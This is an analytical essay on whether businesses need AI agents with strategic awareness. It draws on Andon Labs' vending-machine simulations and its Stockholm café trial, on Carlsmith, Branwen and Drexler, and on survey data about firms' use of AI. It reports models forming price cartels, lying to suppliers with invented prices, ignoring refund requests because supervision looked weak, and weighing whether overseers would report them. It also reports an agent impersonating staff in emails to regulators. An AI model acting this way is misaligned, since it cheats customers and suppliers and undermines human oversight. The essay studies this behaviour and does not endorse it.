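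Claude Opus 4.8 identified money as another source of power when it tried to hold a cartel together. Andon Labs quotes it warning a competitor that it and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and that the competitor would run out of money first in a price war. Futurism reports that the older Opus 4.6 had steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and sold stock to desperate ones at a markup.

### What the tactics earned

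The $11,182 in the table is Opus 5's average when working alone, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard. It had no rivals to make deals with, so no cartel, broken truce or wholesale offer can have contributed to that figure. TechRepublic mistakenly presents it as the average from a year of competition, and Vending Times also places it in the contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. These errors make such tactics look more profitable than they were.

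Opus 5 lost to GPT-5.6 Sol in the Arena. TechFeed gives balances of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded its customers only $8.54 over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of its balance, so Opus 5 saved very little by ignoring complaints.

Andon Labs found no deception in Opus 4.8's runs of the kind it had found with other recent Claude models, only some price-fixing, which was less frequent than before. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs attributes the lower earnings mostly to incompetence rather than better conduct. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left the machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy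 document about a hundred times per run. When Andon Labs had the model reason less, it earned much more, though still less than Opus 4.7. The company suspects that long reasoning had filled the model's working memory and forced it to discard information.

Opus 4.8 may have paid suppliers more because it was honest. Opus 4.7, one of the models that lied, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. A lie can work on a particular supplier. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had asked for $1.00 without success. It then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and Andon Labs reports that the new supplier matched the invented price, saving about a quarter of the cost of each can.

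GPT-5.5 did well without such lies. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, but Andon Labs' posts support his account of the models' conduct. They report that GPT-5.5 cited real prices to suppliers, never accepted an invitation to collude, and finished ahead of both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the Arena. But when the models worked alone, GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524 and Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937. Honest dealing may cost more with suppliers than with rivals, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell from one pair of scores.

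The newest results don't show a simple relationship either. None of the three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 colluded, though all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four Arena games and averaged $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol lied, but when playing alone it earned less than GPT-6 Astra, which did not lie.

### Recognising an option and taking it

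These comparisons are about using leverage dishonestly or against rivals. The efficiency claim is about understanding leverage, which a model can do without using it in either way. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, so its clean record on cartels can't mean that it failed to see the opportunity.

The published record is less informative about Astra and GPT-5.5. Either model might understand how much a cartel would earn and decline anyway, or it might only have learned to refuse anything that resembles price-fixing. The models trained without medical text showed that refusing a request doesn't require much understanding of it.

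A better test would involve leverage that an agent can use without lying. Researchers could let the agent learn that a supplier has just lost its largest customer. An agent that models its own leverage should then make a lower opening offer. If its offers stayed the same, that would suggest either that it was bargaining by habit or that it thought it unfair to press a struggling supplier. Asking it to explain its offer might help distinguish the two.

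Nobody has tested the efficiency claim by comparing a model that has strategic knowledge with an otherwise similar one that lacks it. Every agent in these tests is a general language model trained on text that covers cartels, bankruptcies and monopolies, so the results provide little evidence about whether an agent without that background would have managed the vending machine worse. They fit the byproduct claim better, since Opus 5 went into wholesale on its own initiative.

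In a few places, the agents in these tests also reasoned about overseers. The Arena lets agents report each other for unfair behaviour, and Andon Labs quotes Opus 4.8 wondering whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for". It decided that the rules didn't forbid it and went ahead. When it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity.

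Opus 5 made a similar calculation about refunds. In one run, according to TechRepublic, it reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring the emails because there was no clear penalty. Complaining to management had no visible effect in that test, since every message got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Opus 5 had correctly judged that its supervision was weak. It had also treated its own computing as something to save, which faintly resembles Carlsmith's question about computing power.

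None of this addresses his question about shutdown. The simulation closes a business that can't pay its fee, but the agent has no way to keep its job by persuading, deceiving or obstructing an owner. A model could top this leaderboard without any idea of how to resist being replaced, as one would expect from Nayebi's argument about untested states.

### Prompts, stories and simulations

The instructions might explain much of the behaviour. Andon Labs tells each agent that it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance, which leaves no reward for treating anyone well. A different instruction would probably change what the agents do. TechRepublic cites a test called the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI models manage other AIs, and a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But the instruction to make money contains nothing about dependent customers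 or cash reserves, so it can explain a model's willingness to use leverage but not its knowledge of how leverage works. The instruction is also close to what a real owner might write, as Luna's orders to turn a profit show.

The models might also be imitating stories about business. Fable 5 planned to describe a price agreement as "market stabilization" and noted its "plausible deniability", both stock phrases for people who fix prices. Inventing an offer from a competitor is a common bargaining tactic. If the models were only repeating such phrases and tactics, they would not need to predict how anyone would respond.

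Opus 5.5's other invented price list is hard to explain that way. The model estimated that its current supplier was charging about 1.2 times a benchmark price, and decided to ask a new supplier for about 0.95 times the benchmark. Dividing 0.95 by 1.2 gives 0.79, and Andon Labs found that every price in the email to the new supplier was between 0.78 and 0.80 times the real one. The model told the new supplier that these prices came from a previous distributor whose owner had just retired. The trick probably came from something the model had read, but the model fitted the numbers to this negotiation, much as people do when they learn bargaining from books.

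Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were part of the simulation, and Andon Labs thinks such awareness often helps the model justify what it does. Opus 4.8 sometimes used the same knowledge to guess which punishments the simulation's designers might have programmed. Both uses make the tests a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat real people. They do less to weaken the tests as evidence of understanding, because an agent that knows the stakes aren't real still has to work out the strategy, as a chess player does. They also show models reasoning about the people who set the test, much as o3 did about its graders.

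Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, is not reassured by the fact that the test was a simulation. In TechFeed's summary of his view, nobody has shown that AI models can tell a benchmark from a real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. Anthropic's own assessment of Opus 5, published five days before Andon Labs' results, found less deception than in the company's other recent models. Both findings may be right for their own settings, since Anthropic ran its standard audits and Andon Labs ran a contest for money.

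The number of runs is also small. In unpublished Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

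### Real shops and real money

Evidence from real businesses removes the doubt about simulation but raises several others. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines, run by six different language models, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales (not profit), according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Observer reports that an early machine at Anthropic's offices lost money at first and that staff talked the agent running it into steep discounts. The agent also claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

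The most ambitious trial is a café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona began to run in the spring of 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that when Mona received the lease, it listed its priorities, which included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and meeting the deadline for a $13,000 deposit. Most of the list involved people whose consent the café needed, and a founder's list would look similar. Mona then advertised for staff, turned down candidates without enough experience of speciality coffee, and hired two baristas.

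Mona also found income that an ordinary café might have missed. One customer bought 300 free-coffee codes to give away, paying $952, or about $3.17 each. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. In two weeks the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,659, before costs.

The same agent, Mona, missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to buy emergency supplies through a grocery delivery service. One delivery came at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off to receive it. In a separate 48-hour period, Mona placed ten orders with one supplier and wasted $106 in delivery fees. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona suggested using the high-speed oven and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably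 explode. The baristas began displaying its odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

None of these failures came from ignorance of power. Mona could name the people who might stop the café from opening, yet it forgot the wholesaler's order deadline week after week. Carlsmith counts knowledge as strategic awareness only if it shapes plans. Mona's knowledge did this best at the start, when the agent had a document to analyse, and worst in routine dealings that depended on remembering the previous week.

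Mona's most worrying act, impersonating two employees in emails to city regulators, is also hard to interpret. It could have been strategic, if Mona expected officials to respond better to a person than to an AI. But the office vending agent had claimed to be a human in a blazer without any evident advantage, and Mona may have been equally confused about whose name to sign. Mona's reasoning before it sent the emails might show whether it was being strategic or was confused. So might a test in which the regulator had said it was happy to deal with an AI.

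The café also had staff who could catch mistakes. Fortune (2026) reports that when Andon Labs describes a business as run with no humans, it means no human decision-makers, and that the agents still employ people for physical work. Swedish labour authorities examined the café, and it passed. Because Mona depended so heavily on staff and on Andon Labs itself, its two weeks can't show what an agent must understand to keep a business going for years. Even if the café prospered, it could not refute the necessity claim, because an agent that draws up a list of landlords and regulators plainly has some model of who controls what.

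In another trial, seven AI agents received $300 each, and after 72 hours none had earned any revenue. Many people with $300 would also fail to find a first customer in three days. The vending simulation, by contrast, starts an agent with a machine, a location and people walking past who want a drink. A business without those has to persuade strangers to pay, and so far the detailed reasoning about dependence and price wars comes from agents that did not have to do that.

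## Whether the market would settle for narrower systems

Vending machines and cafés run by AI agents show how the agents behave when given a whole business, but few owners go that far. Most firms decide job by job how much to hand over. Even if developers could build narrow systems that did most of a firm's work without strategic awareness, the market would settle for them only if firms preferred them to broader systems that did more.

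Carlsmith doubts that the market would always settle for narrower systems. He writes that the tasks people want AI to do contain many "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". But he lists several reasons why demand for strategically aware planners might be weaker than that suggests. Specialised systems have advantages, as in factories, and may need less planning and less understanding of power. The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked one or both, which could be evidence of what the economy will want as well as of what developers could build at the time. Firms might also avoid strategically aware planners because they are risky or might deserve moral concern. Carlsmith expects many other kinds of system to work alongside the strategically aware ones, and thinks it possible that the strategically aware ones will hardly matter.

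### Why agents might displace tools

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that customers will not stay with AI that only gives advice. His economic argument is that human overseers become a bottleneck. If a person who oversees a trading algorithm accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. As the algorithm improves, the firm gains more by removing the person.

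People can also become the main source of errors. In "advanced chess", a human and a computer play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, Branwen writes, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick. Humans now mostly prepare the openings.

Branwen also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think learns faster than one that takes whatever it is given. He offers a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act when that helps and otherwise just report its answer. The proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had not learned this well enough.

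He concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly says that AI companies are now trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

However, Branwen's examples support a claim about acting, but hardly any claim about understanding power. A trading algorithm, a chess program and a system that picks the next YouTube video can all act without a person in the loop, and none needs a model of who could shut it down. His argument therefore bears on Carlsmith's holes only for jobs, like running a business, where acting well also requires a model of other people. Most of his examples also involve decisions that people cannot make quickly or often enough, which is less true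 of choosing a landlord.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler thinks the incentive to build general-purpose agents is surprisingly weak. No single service, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, needs every ability an AI could have, so someone buying one service gains nothing from a system that has them all. A general system is also harder to check. With a modular system, developers can test the parts separately, reuse the ones that work, ask independent reviewers to look for flaws in a proposal, and set rival versions against each other. Faults are also easier to find when the parts are separate.

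Drexler adds that shared learning makes services cheap. A thousand self-driving cars that pool their data gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and the developer spreads the cost of training over all of them. He published this in 2019, before general language models became the usual starting point for building AI services, and the argument now partly favors general systems. A company that sells one general model for translation, coding and bookkeeping spreads the cost of training over all three, while a company that trains a bookkeeping model from scratch has to recover the cost from bookkeepers alone.

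Drexler and Carlsmith disagree less than they seem to. Carlsmith points out that many of Drexler's arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals. An AI purchasing manager with fixed parameters and a one-year budget doesn't fit either description, and Drexler counts bounded agents among the services people will buy. Drexler does deny that competition will push executives to give up strategic decisions. He argues that the more important a decision is, the more an executive risks and the less she gains by handing it over, so he expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

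He still expects people to build the dangerous kind of agent unless somebody actively prevents them, because so many want to. Good AI services would also make it easier to build. He warns that people might build highly adaptive agents just to make as much money as possible. An owner who cares only about profit might well prefer a single system that she can tell to make money, as Andon Labs told Luna, to a collection of services she has to coordinate herself.

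### What firms have bought so far

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. The share had been about 9% in mid-2025. But the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used "in producing goods or services" and started asking about AI used in any business function, so the new wording probably explains part of the increase. These figures also cover every kind of AI, and the share of firms with agents must be smaller.

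*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that among firms that had adopted AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. That 45% is about one in twelve of all American firms. So firms do want help with strategy, although the category is broad enough to include having a chatbot summarise a rival's annual report as well as asking it which market to enter.

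Two-thirds of the users relied on AI only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. This fits Drexler's view that executives would take advice from AI but keep the decision themselves. It is weaker evidence against strategic awareness, because giving good advice on strategy takes much the same knowledge as deciding on it. Firms that used AI more widely also did better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money and staff to try it with.

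The best evidence about agents in particular comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 agents that were in use or on trial. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, whereas one of Andon Labs' simulated years involves thousands of messages. Most did bounded jobs for a human user, such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians, helping sales staff look after customers, or helping engineers sort out technical incidents. Even customer-facing agents usually supported an expert, who checked their output.

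Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately give up capability in exchange for control. How long they will keep doing so depends on why they do it. The builders named reliability as their biggest problem. If organisations restrict agents because agents make mistakes, they will probably loosen the restrictions as mistakes become rarer, which is the pressure Branwen describes. If customers, insurers or courts insist that a person be responsible, better models will change much less. The survey can't settle this, because it closed at the end of October 2025 and Pan and colleagues found many of the participants through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents.

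The same study gives reason to doubt that firms are choosing narrow systems. In 17 of the 20 teams, the agent ran on a leading model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and 70% of the surveyed agents used an off-the-shelf model without further training. The teams said that running costs were negligible compared with the wages of doctors or senior engineers. One team with a very large volume of work trained its own model to save money, so cost per task can favour specialisation. But in most cases the firm bought a model trained on text about bankruptcies, takeovers and strikes, and used it for a narrow task.

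### A purchasing manager or a ranking tool

Suppose a bicycle maker buys $5 million of parts a year in 2,000 orders. Its buyer costs $90,000 a year and spends 45 minutes on each order, or 1,500 hours a year, so her time costs $60 an hour. For $10,000 a year, the firm could give her a tool that ranks suppliers by price, lateness and defects. For $40,000, it could have an autonomous purchasing manager, and she would review some of its orders and spend the rest of her time on other work.

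The cost depends heavily on how many orders she has to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which two systems with nearly the same accuracy needed very different amounts of human review, 29.6% and 39.2%, to reach the same reliability. Applied to the bicycle maker's orders, at 45 minutes per review, those shares give:

| Arrangement | Software | Buyer's time | Total |
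|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool; she decides every order | $10,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Purchasing manager; she reviews 29.6% | $40,000 | $26,640 | $66,640 |
| Purchasing manager; she reviews 39.2% | $40,000 | $35,280 | $75,280 |

The purchasing manager is cheaper until she has to review two-thirds of the agent's orders. But the reliability target in that test was only 76%, and a firm that buys brakes would want a much higher one, which means more review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people check less carefully when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), testing long sequences of actions costs so much more than testing single answers that most firms can't afford to do it reliably before deployment. They therefore need people to supervise the agent as it works.

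At best the purchasing manager saves about $33,000, or 0.67% of what the firm spends on parts. It would lose that advantage if it paid 0.67% more than the buyer on average, or made one $330,000 mistake every ten years. An agent could easily lose that much. In Andon Labs' simulation, Opus 4.8 paid suppliers far more than Opus 4.7 did and had low earnings. The firm would also be responsible for whatever the agent signed. If the agent ordered 10,000 of the wrong tyres, the supplier would expect payment, and the software company might well refuse to cover the loss.

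Speed hardly matters here. If parts take 15 working days to arrive and a request spends one of those days on the buyer's desk, removing that step makes deliveries about 7% faster. A rival that switched to a purchasing manager would gain less than a cent on each dollar of parts. That is much less pressure than a trading firm faces when its rivals can act twice as fast.

The two products need different amounts of strategic awareness. Suppose the firm splits $1 million of brake orders equally between two suppliers, and one offers 6% off in return for all the orders. The ranking tool compares today's prices and puts that offer first because it saves $60,000. But the other supplier might stop making brakes if it lost its orders. The remaining one could then charge 15% more than today's price the following year, which would cost the firm an extra $150,000. The offer is worth taking only if the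 chance of that price rise is below 40%.

The buyer can make that judgement because she knows how much the smaller supplier depends on her orders. If the chance is 50%, turning the offer down is worth $15,000 on average, nearly half of what the purchasing manager saves in a year. A purchasing manager that lacked her knowledge would make the same mistake as the tool, with nobody to correct it. This illustrates the efficiency claim on a small scale, because the firm can do without strategic awareness in the software as long as it pays a person who has it.

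Wages give firms the most reason to automate decisions that need little strategic understanding. Forty-five minutes of the buyer's time costs 18% of the value of a $250 order, whereas a full working week on a $100,000 contract costs only 2.4%. A firm would therefore automate the small repeat orders first. On large contracts it would save relatively little in wages but could gain a good deal from better judgement, which it can get from a system that only advises the buyer. It might ask the ranking tool to warn the buyer when an order would leave the firm with only one supplier. To do that well, the tool would need a model of how the firm's orders affect its suppliers, so demand for strategic understanding can grow even while a person makes every decision.

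### Whether developers could hold strategic awareness back

Developers sometimes withhold abilities that customers would buy. In September 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model. A company can enforce such a limit request by request. If somebody asks for a program that breaks into a server, the model can refuse or a separate filter can block the request, without affecting a customer who wants help with invoices.

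Strategic awareness is much harder to withhold this way, because ordinary business requests depend on it. A filter that blocked every answer that relied on understanding other people's interests would block advice on which supplier to pay first, how to word a price rise and whether to match a rival's offer. OpenAI can leave out advanced hacking and still have a product for nearly all of its customers, but few businesses would pay much for an assistant that understood nothing about suppliers or rivals.

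Refusals also address a different danger, that a user might misuse the model's skill. The worry about strategic awareness is that the model will use its understanding in its own plans. Refusing a user's question about leverage would not prevent that, so the developer would have to change the training text.

The model's knowledge of its own situation would be the easiest part to give up commercially. The bicycle maker needs its purchasing manager to know what suppliers want and which orders need approval. It has little use for one that knows how its developer retrains models or what it would take to avoid replacement, so a developer that removed this knowledge might lose few sales. But customers probably wouldn't pay extra for a model without it, so the developer would have to bear the cost of filtering unless a regulator or an insurer required it. The developer would also have to remove the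 knowledge from the general model that all of its customers share, including those who want help with AI research and would miss it most.
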